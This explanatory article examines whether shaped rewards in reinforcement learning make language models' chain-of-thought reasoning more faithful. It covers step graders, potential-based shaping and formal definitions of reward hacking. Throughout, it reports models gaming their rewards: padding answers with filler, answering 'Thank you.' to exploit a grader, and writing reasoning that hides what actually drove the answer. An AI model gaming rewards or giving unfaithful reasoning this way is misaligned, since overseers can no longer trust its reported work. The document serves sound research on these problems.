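# Does reward-shaped reinforcement learning make a model's reasoning more faithful, or only raise the proxy reward?

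## What is rewarded and what is wanted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Developers train this behaviour largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, some procedure scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring text more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. Many researchers also reward the reasoning itself, based on its length, the apparent correctness of its steps, or some measure of how much the answer depends on it. They call this reward shaping.

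Every term added to the reward is a proxy. Nobody can measure good reasoning directly, so training rewards something measurable that usually accompanies it. When that measure rises, the model may be reasoning better, or it may have learned to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming.

### How the training works

Many experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model in training (the policy) writes a group of solutions, and a checker or grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each solution is rated relative to the others in its group. The update then makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average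 solutions less likely, with limits to keep each update small.

A solution with score $r_i$ gets the value $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, and when the reward depends only on the answer, every token in the solution gets that same value. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token in a right solution gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

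Those ones and zeros are an outcome reward. A program assigns them by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the model's code against tests. Training on this reward alone is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in nearly this way, with one extra reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags.

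A step reward instead assigns a score at the end of each reasoning step. Few problems come with a program that can check a step written in ordinary language, so the scores usually come from a second model, a step grader (called a "process reward model", or PRM, in the literature). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish graders trained to predict whether a step is correct from graders trained to predict how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The two kinds can disagree, as an example below shows.

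### Why reward the steps at all

Step rewards are attractive partly because an outcome reward gives so little information about a long solution. In the later part of R1-Zero's training, each solution could run to 65,536 tokens, and a single reward for the answer applied to all of them. If thirty steps are sound and a slip in the thirty-first makes the answer wrong, GRPO with an outcome reward penalizes the sound steps as much as the slip, whereas a step reward can identify the slip.

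The other attraction of step feedback, also listed in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), is that it can catch a solution that goes wrong partway through but still reaches the right answer. An outcome reward gives such a solution full credit. Such solutions are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model read the right-answer solutions of three other models on competition-style mathematics, and it found unreliable reasoning in 20–40% of them. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

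How serious these flaws are depends on how strict the marker is. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the unsound right answers of a small outcome-trained model into six types. The most frequent was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero, which many teachers would call a lack of rigour. Other types are plainly wrong, such as numerical coincidence, which they illustrate by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because every right answer the small model had reached on them was unsound. They counted unsound right answers in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates can't be used as averages, but they show that the problem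 extended beyond small models.

### One problem, four solutions

In this example problem, two vans each carry 2 crates, each crate holds 12 lamps, and the task is to find the total number of lamps. The answer is 48. Here are four invented solutions that all end in 48.

- The worked solution: "Two vans with 2 crates each carry 2 × 2 = 4 crates. Four crates of 12 lamps hold 4 × 12 = 48 lamps." The model's answer came out of these lines. Change "4 crates" to "5 crates", let the model carry on, and it answers 60.
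- The after-the-fact solution has exactly the same words. This time, though, the model would have answered 48 without writing anything, and it still answers 48 if someone deletes the lines or slips a mistake into them.
- The lucky solution: "Add the 2 vans to the 2 crates to get 4 crates. Then 4 × 12 = 48." Adding vans to crates is nonsense, and with three vans it would give 5 crates where there are 6. But the model did get its answer this way, and if the 4 changes, so does the answer.
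- The padded solution runs to three hundred words: "The question concerns lamps. Lamps come in crates. A crate holds 12 lamps. Wait, let me check that. Yes, a crate holds 12 lamps..." Every sentence is true, none of them multiplies anything, and the last line gives 48.

Three properties come apart here. Step correctness is whether each written step is true and follows from what precedes it; only the lucky solution lacks it. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The worked solution has it and so, awkwardly, does the lucky one, since its bad addition really was the route to 48. Depth is how much reasoning the model does, and here the padded solution wins easily if depth means length, though it contains the least work. (Researchers also measure depth by the number of steps, by reflective phrases like "let me check", or by computation inside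 the network.)

Now suppose that each reward works perfectly and measures exactly what its designer meant it to measure.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Grader of step correctness | Grader of likely success | Length reward | Reward for dependence on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | pays | pays | pays | pays little | pays |
| After-the-fact | pays | pays | pays | pays little | pays nothing |
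| Lucky | pays | marks down the first step | pays | pays little | pays |
| Padded | pays | pays | pays | pays most | pays nothing |

All four solutions have the same score in the outcome column. If they made up a GRPO group, the update would be zero. If the group also included a few wrong answers, the update would make all four more likely. The two kinds of step grader disagree about the lucky solution. A grader of likely success rates the "4 crates" step highly, however the model got the 4, because the model will nearly always reach 48 once the text contains that step.

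The first two rows matter more. The worked and after-the-fact solutions are the same text, so any grader that only reads the text must give them the same score. Even a grader that judged step correctness perfectly, and so could eliminate every false step, would have no direct way to favour reasoning that the model uses. Telling the two solutions apart requires intervening on the model, for example by cutting its reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) calls the size of that change causal importance. It treats this separately from sufficiency, which is whether an outside reader could reach the answer from the reasoning alone.

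### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers use the word "faithfulness" to mean different things. In research on explanations, it has the meaning given above. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier definition, on which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In work on summarising, or on answering questions from documents, a faithful text is one that agrees with the document supplied, which is better called source fidelity. If the model is given a delivery note listing vans and crates, the after-the-fact solution can match the note line by line, and so have perfect source fidelity, while playing no part in producing the answer.

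Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) use "faithfulness" more loosely in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They want rewards to "encourage faithfulness of intermediate steps" shortly after criticizing inconsistencies and factual errors in chains of thought, so they seem to mean something close to step correctness. A paper that reports a gain in "faithfulness" may therefore have measured any of these three properties.

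### The early work, 2022–2023

Research on step supervision and research on faithfulness began separately, on models much weaker than today's. The numbers from that work are out of date, but researchers still use its distinctions and several of its tests.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The model got 23.5% of final answers wrong after reinforcement learning on final answers, and 22.3% wrong after imitating human-written solutions. The two versions differed more in trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. It was 19.8% for the model trained on final answers and 11.4% for the imitator. In one solution to a problem about face masks, the final-answer model wrote that "there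 are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total. When a reward model picked the best of 96 samples, the final-answer model's trace error fell to 12.4%, while reinforcement learning with a step grader reached 3.8%.

The 12.4% trace error is uncertain, ranging from 2.1% if both annotators had to object to 22.8% if only one did. It also comes from a model that started from just five worked examples. When final-answer training started from a model that had already imitated human solutions, and a reward model again picked the best sample, trace error was 3.7%, as low as with the step grader. Uesato and colleagues also warned that written steps need not show the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

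Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scaled up step supervision at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition-style problems, and the team trained a step grader on the marks. A model built on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the grader picked one, which was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. The team attributed the gap to credit assignment, since nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error somewhere and a grader learns very little from the fact that an attempt failed.

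This result is often cited in favour of step rewards, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model on the grader's scores. They used the grader only to choose among the model's solutions. They did see an early form of the padded solution when labellers built solutions step by step from the model's suggestions. The labellers often got stuck in long runs of "neutral" steps, which were reasonable and correct but made hardly any progress. The scoring rule that later worked best counted neutral steps as positive.

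In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman gave models prompts containing a hint towards a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Researchers still disagree about how much this omission shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

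Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and counted how often the answer changed. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. How much the reasoning improved accuracy did not reliably predict how much the answers depended on it. On a logic test, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other task except algebra. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks, and models were also less faithful on easier addition problems, presumably because they could do without the written steps. The team treated each test as ruling out one kind of failure, and noted that reasoning can influence the answer and still misdescribe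 how the model reached it.

### Two predictions

Suppose a team adds a step grader to its training, and over the run the grader's average score climbs from 0.6 to 0.9.

If the reasoning has improved, a human marker or a grader not used in training should also find fewer wrong steps. If it has also become more faithful, altering a step should change the answer more often than before. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to expect better steps. It argues that even outcome rewards favour correct reasoning, because correct chains reach right answers more often than incorrect ones do, though it grants that a bias left over from earlier training can produce the right answer by coincidence. Rewarding the steps themselves ought to favour correct reasoning more strongly.

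The rival prediction is that the score no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure, so the independent marker finds as many errors as before, or more. A step grader is a learned model with blind spots. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using one makes the reward gameable at the level of steps, a problem RLVR had removed from the checking of answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit regular quirks in a grader's scores without reasoning any better. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained on step rewards alone often wrote long chains of individually plausible lines that were contradictory as a whole. This evidence comes from one very small model, with another language model as the judge. But the survey by Liu and colleagues also finds that the advantage of step graders is clearer when they select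 among finished solutions, as in the OpenAI work, than when they supply the reward during reinforcement learning.

A shaped reward could also make reasoning steps more correct without making them more faithful, since a grader that reads only text cannot distinguish steps that produced the answer from steps that justify an answer already reached. Studies disagree about how plain outcome rewards affect faithfulness. Yu and colleagues found that these rewards do not reliably make a model's answer depend more on its reasoning, whereas *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that GRPO strengthened the causal link between the two. Attributing a gain to a shaped reward therefore requires a second run with the same outcome reward but without the extra term.

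## What theory guarantees about added rewards

A comparison run without the added reward shows what that reward did, but for some kinds of added reward, mathematics settles part of the question before training starts. Potential-based shaping, a family of added rewards introduced in 1999, provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it can't make wrong answers score higher than right ones. The same proof implies that it can't encourage faithful reasoning by making it the best behaviour if it wasn't already the best under the original reward.

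### Potential-based shaping

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than going to the goal.

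Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy a year later. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay for changes in it. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the bicycle's positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and $\gamma$ is 1, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. The round trip costs 2, as it did before anyone added anything.

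For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next step, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Over a solution that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If every finished solution has potential zero, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question. Good and bad solutions to a question therefore get the same added reward, so it doesn't change which solutions are best.

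The general proof also covers discounting and environments with chance in them. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the most reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')]$. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

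This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action available in a state, so the ranking of those actions does not change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

The requirement that finished solutions have potential zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017), is easy to overlook. The bicycle has only one goal, so any potential at that goal is harmless. In text generation, every finished solution is its own end state, and a potential that differs between them is an ordinary reward for finished solutions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims invariance for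 a "thinking reward", but in its derivation the terms over a complete response add up to that response's thinking score. This score varies between responses, so the standard theorem does not seem to cover it without some further condition.

The potential can be anything, even something wrong, and it may change during training, which is convenient if it comes from a grader or from the current model's success rate. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) cites Ng, Harada and Russell's stronger result that no other added reward preserves the best policies in every environment. Any other added reward that does preserve them must rely on a special property of the environment, as some discussed below do.

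The guarantee does not cover learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from productive states. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Given the same experiences, a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no added rewards but starts with estimates higher by $\Phi(s)$.

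### One example under five rules

Most step rewards do not have this form. The trainer combines a grader's scores, multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the outcome reward. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the weight is 0.1 and a right answer earns a reward of 1. An honest solution has three good steps, scoring 0.9 each, and a right answer. A padded solution has three steps with the same scores, then 21 lines of filler scoring 0.5 each, and a wrong answer.

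Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) devised the Clip and Delta rules in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* after summed scores led their own models to pad their output. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed using the minimum score instead of the sum.

| Rule | Contribution of the step scores | Honest, right | Filler, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
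| Sum | 0.1 × sum of the scores | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| Average | 0.1 × mean score | 1.09 | 0.055 |
| Clip, threshold 0.7 | 0.1 × sum of min(score − 0.7, 0) | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Delta | 0.1 × first score | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.1 × lowest score | 1.09 | 0.05 |

**Sum.** The honest solution scores 1 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 1.27, and the rival scores 0.1 × (2.7 + 10.5) = 1.32. They tie at 20 filler lines, and each further line adds 0.05 without limit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs, and that even a one-time bonus can change which run scores highest. The best solution under the sum is a right answer with filler, which scores 2.32 here, so a model able to find it would still get the question right. But padding is far easier to learn than mathematics, and a model that can't yet solve a problem can already gain reward by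 adding filler.

**Average.** Dividing by the number of steps removes the reward for filler, and since a mean score can't exceed 1, no wrong answer can earn more than 0.1. But a model can still raise its reward by diluting a bad step with more good ones. A right answer with two sound steps scored 0.9 and a false one scored 0.1 has a mean of 0.63 and a total reward of 1.063. Splitting the two sound steps into ten short lines, each still scoring 0.9, raises the mean to 9.1/11, or 0.83, and the total to 1.083, even though the false step is unchanged. In constructed examples, Gao and colleagues found that repeating the last sentence enough times could also lift a solution's score above the original's.

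**Clip** gives each step a reward of $\min(r - \eta, 0)$, where $r$ is the step's score and $\eta$ is a threshold. No step can raise the total reward, and any step that scores below the threshold lowers it. Each line of the filler, which scores 0.5, therefore loses 0.02, as does a difficult but correct step that the grader happens to score at 0.5. A correct solution gets 0.98 if it includes the difficult step and 1.00 if it omits that step and just states the result. Filler that scores above the threshold is not penalized.

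In a solution with $K$ steps, Delta gives step $k$ a reward of $r_k - r_{k+1}$, except that the next-to-last step gets its own score and the last gets nothing. These rewards sum to $r_1$, the score of the first step. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but the model writes the first step, so $r_1$ differs between solutions to the same question. Opening with a safe restatement that scores 0.99 raises the honest solution's total reward from 1.09 to 1.099.

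The total also doesn't show how Delta works during training. Gao and colleagues credit each step with the rewards from that step onwards, which for step $k$ add up to $0.1\,r_k$ plus the outcome reward. Training therefore pushes every step but the last towards a high score of its own. A platitude scored 0.95 in the middle of a solution gets more credit than a hard step scored 0.6, regardless of how much each contributes to the answer.

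**Minimum.** Only the worst step counts. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by replacing each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i ,$$

which gives nearly all the weight to the lowest scores when $T$ is small. At their setting of $T = 0.1$, the rival's 24 steps come to 0.501, against a true minimum of 0.5. Filler no longer helps, but neither does work, since an extra step can lower the minimum and can never raise it. One vacuous line that scores 0.99 contributes 0.099, more than the 0.09 from three good steps. With no check on the answer, the vacuous line wins outright, and Cheng and colleagues' models did learn to reply "Thank you." when only the grader supplied the reward.

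A small weight protects less than the table suggests, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If every solution in a group is right, each reward is 1 + 0.1$x$, where $x$ is the combined step score. Subtracting the average removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.1. If half the group earns 1.063 and the other half 1.083, the rescaled rewards are −1 and +1, as large as if half the solutions had been wrong. The same happens when every solution is wrong. So on the easiest and hardest questions, the model learns only from the step scores, and giving them a small weight doesn't limit their effect unless the trainer drops the division.

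### Step scores that cancel out

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two invariance methods to step graders. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts from each step's score the mean score of that solution:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}.$$

The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so each solution's total reward equals its outcome reward. In the running example, the honest solution's three scores become 0, and the rival's become three of +0.35 and 21 of −0.05, which leaves totals of exactly 1 and 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRM allows corrections based on the whole history of step rewards but works only for tasks that end, such as solving a problem.

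*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), for video-game agents. The version for language models compares finished solutions. If the grader's rewards would raise a wrong solution's total to that of the best right one, ADOPS deducts enough to leave it just below. If a right solution's total is too low, ADOPS raises it to match the best. Wrong solutions can still differ in total reward, which potential-based shaping would not allow.

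To test these methods, Forbes and colleagues used about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from VersaPRM, a dataset that labels every reasoning line +1 or −1. For each question, they found the highest total of step labels and outcome reward. Of all solutions, 52.2% had right answers. Under the plain sum, only 7.4% were right and tied for the top, while 44.8% were right but fell below it. Another 3.2% were wrong but at the top. Under Delta, 13.5% were wrong but at the top. This can happen because Delta's first-step rule gives 0 + 1 to a wrong answer with a good first step and 1 − 1 to a right answer with a bad one. GRM and ADOPS placed every right answer at the top and no wrong ones.

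The perfect scores follow from the algebra, and Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on any of these rewards. Their count also treats ranking one right answer above another as an error, although that is the purpose of a step reward. Most of the errors under the plain sum are right answers that scored below some other solution, and that other solution may often have been right as well. The 3.2% is the better measure of how often the grader's scores gave a wrong answer the highest reward.

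Whether a cancelling term affects training depends on how the trainer assigns credit. GRPO in its simplest form gives each solution one total, so GRM's zero-sum scores have no effect. A potential-based term has no effect either, because all solutions in a group share the question and therefore the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$. The scores do matter if the trainer credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Under GRM, the steps of a correct solution with scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then receive credits of 1.000, 0.973 and 0.947, so the faulty step gets the least credit.

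Some papers use the form of potential-based shaping but claim less than the theorem guarantees. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, applies its shaping term to whole solutions within GRPO and describes the theorem as a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats potential-based shaping as a model for a good step signal, because the true value of an unfinished proof is unknown.

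### A deliberate tax on length

Invariance may also be undesirable. A model that reaches 48 lamps in three hundred words gets the same outcome reward as one that needs two lines, and Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, argue that training should not keep treating these solutions as equal. They cut each solution into segments and estimate a potential, $\Phi$, at every boundary. To do this, they make the model answer from that point in about 16 tokens, repeat this several times, and use the share of correct answers as $\Phi$.

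They then let the discount factor depend on the segment's length $L_k$. It falls in a straight line from 1 for very short segments to a floor of 0.9 for long ones. Writing $\Delta_k$ for the rise in potential over the segment, the shaping term is

$$\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k) = \gamma_k\Delta_k - (1 - \gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_k).$$

Ai and colleagues call the subtracted part a reasoning tax. It grows with the length of the segment and with how close the model already was to an answer. Suppose a long segment, with $\gamma_k = 0.9$, raises the potential by 1/8. It earns 0.1 if the potential started at 1/8, but only 0.0375 if it started at 6/8. Without the tax, it would earn 0.125 in both cases.

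Instead of invariance, they prove what they call task consistency, which means that every correct solution has a higher total reward than every wrong one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. They used a weight of 0.3. On three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO, and solutions were 23% to 32% shorter. These results don't show whether the steps in the shorter solutions were sounder, or whether the answers depended more on those steps.

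One of their variations shows that training can fail even when the total rewards rank solutions correctly. With the floor at 0.7, solutions became about a quarter shorter again and accuracy collapsed. At that floor, a long segment that raises the potential from 6/8 to 7/8 loses 0.1375, so training penalizes progress. Ai and colleagues say the model cut its reasoning short to avoid this penalty. The task-consistency proof doesn't depend on the floor, so right solutions still had higher totals than wrong ones, but the signals to individual segments taught the model to stop before finding them.

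Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), an earlier method, has a different problem because it leaves out part of the potential difference. Its bonus equals the final outcome minus the current potential, so a solution that ends well gets a larger bonus if it passed through states in which success looked unlikely. Ai and colleagues warn that a model could learn to enter such states just to recover from them. Late in MRT training, they saw spikes in how often the potential fell between segments. This is consistent with their suspicion, but unstable training could also have caused the spikes.

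### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when training on a proxy could make things worse by the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

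A proxy reward is unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two behaviors. In one example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Its main theorem shows that if a set of policies contains an open set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards is constant there. Containing an open set means roughly that each policy in some region can change its probabilities slightly in every direction and stay in the region. The theorem holds because a policy's average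 reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If two nonconstant linear functions do not rise in exactly the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other.

An outcome reward can rank models in the wrong order when their answers vary. Suppose a right answer reached by sound steps has a true value of 2, a right answer reached by luck has 1 and a wrong answer has 0, while the outcome reward gives them 1, 1 and 0. If three models each always produce a different one of these results, the outcome reward ties the first two but never reverses the true order. Language models sample their answers, however, so one model can produce a mix of results. A model that is always right by luck averages an outcome reward of 1 and a true value of 1. A model that reasons soundly nine times in ten and answers wrongly otherwise averages an outcome reward of 0.9 and a true value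 of 1.8, so the outcome reward ranks it below the lucky model.

So plain outcome rewards and summed step scores are both hackable in this sense, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets. But useful unhackable proxies exist on a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

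Under this definition, one reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss in true reward and however unlikely training is to reach it. The definition even counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking then occurs only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a step reward, with the starting model as reference, this would mean that the fully trained model reasons worse than it did at the start.

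The theorem also fits faithfulness badly because it needs a true reward defined on states and actions, which here are text. The worked solution to the lamp problem and the one written after the fact are the same text, so they would get the same reward.

### The dilemma

Suppose two models always answer the lamp problem correctly. One writes the worked solution, and its answer depends on those lines. The other writes the padded solution, which plays no part in producing its answer. Both get the maximum outcome reward. If an added reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, both models are still best and have equal total reward, so the added reward can't favour the faithful one. This holds for potential-based shaping, GRM and ADOPS, and would hold even if the grader behind them measured faithfulness perfectly.

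An added reward that favours the worked solution over the padded one must remove the padded one from the set of best policies. Which policies remain depends on how faithfulness is measured. A perfect measure would be fine, but trainers only have proxies, so the target becomes whichever right-answer solution the proxy scores highest. Task consistency of the kind Ai and colleagues prove limits the damage to solutions with right answers, at least in the ranking. Among those solutions, the model can still split steps, leave out the hard ones or open with a platitude. A trainer can have either a guarantee against gaming or a preference for faithful reasoning, but these theorems don't provide both.

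The argument describes where training would end if it fully optimized the reward, but real training stops long before that. A model that is still wrong half the time can raise its outcome reward, and some ways of doing so may also improve its reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues. A reward that gives two fully trained models the same score may still make one of them much easier to reach through training.

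Invariant shaping could steer the path in this way in Q-learning, because Wiewiora's result shows that it is equivalent to choosing the initial value estimates, and a learner that stops early keeps some trace of them. Language-model training usually adjusts the policy directly, which leaves less room for this effect. If the trainer credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, a potential-based term contributes $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the credit of a step taken in state $s_t$. That amount is the same for every possible step, so on average it does not change the update. It can make the updates more or less noisy, which matters for a finite run but does not push towards faithful solutions. This cancellation does not occur in SHAPE, because it credits each segment with only its own shaping term. For the same reason, the invariance theorem would not cover SHAPE even without the length tax.

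The starting model matters more directly. Many trainers, including Gao and colleagues, subtract a penalty for drifting away from it, of size $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The best policy then gives each solution $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

When training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, two correct solutions that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had in that model. If the model began by writing three padded correct solutions for every worked one, it still does so after training, though it writes both kinds more often. An outcome reward therefore doesn't change the balance between faithful and unfaithful correct answers that earlier training produced.

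The formula also shows that the dilemma is a matter of degree, which depends on $\beta$. Suppose the added reward gives worked solutions 0.1 more than padded ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the ratio of worked to padded solutions by $e$, about 2.7, so odds of three to one against worked solutions become nearly even. A solution that earns the same 0.1 by fooling the grader gains by the same factor, but it stays rare if the starting model almost never writes it. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the factor is $e^{100}$, and even a very rare trick can become dominant if training runs long enough to find it.

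## Experiments that reward length, reflection or depth

The simplest rewards to add need no grader, because a program can count tokens, or words such as "wait", and add the count to the outcome reward. In some runs, solutions have grown longer without any reward for length. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model whose solutions grew longer, from a starting length of about 500 tokens, as its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. A trainer might hope to reach that accuracy sooner by rewarding length directly.

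Other figures from the same team suggest the opposite. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,792 tokens when it answered correctly on a standard mathematics test and 10,485 when it answered incorrectly. Hard questions probably explain part of that gap, since the model writes more on them and gets them wrong more often, but the gap still shows that length and correctness are only loosely related.

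### Rewards for longer answers

Chen, Min and colleagues tried one reward for length and one for "reasoning actions". For solution $i$ they are

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_i}{L_{\max}} + C_i, \qquad R_{\text{action}} = \frac{\min(A_i, 20)}{20} + C_i .$$

$C_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. $L_i$ is the solution's length and $L_{\max}$ is the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. $A_i$ counts the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively".

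Under the length reward, a right answer that fills a tenth of the window scores 1.1 and one that fills nine tenths scores 1.9. Wrong answers of the same lengths score −0.9 and −0.1. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, a property that Ai and colleagues proved for SHAPE. Accuracy still fell. The model's solutions grew longer than under any other method the team tried, and a growing share of them hit the end of the window before reaching an answer.

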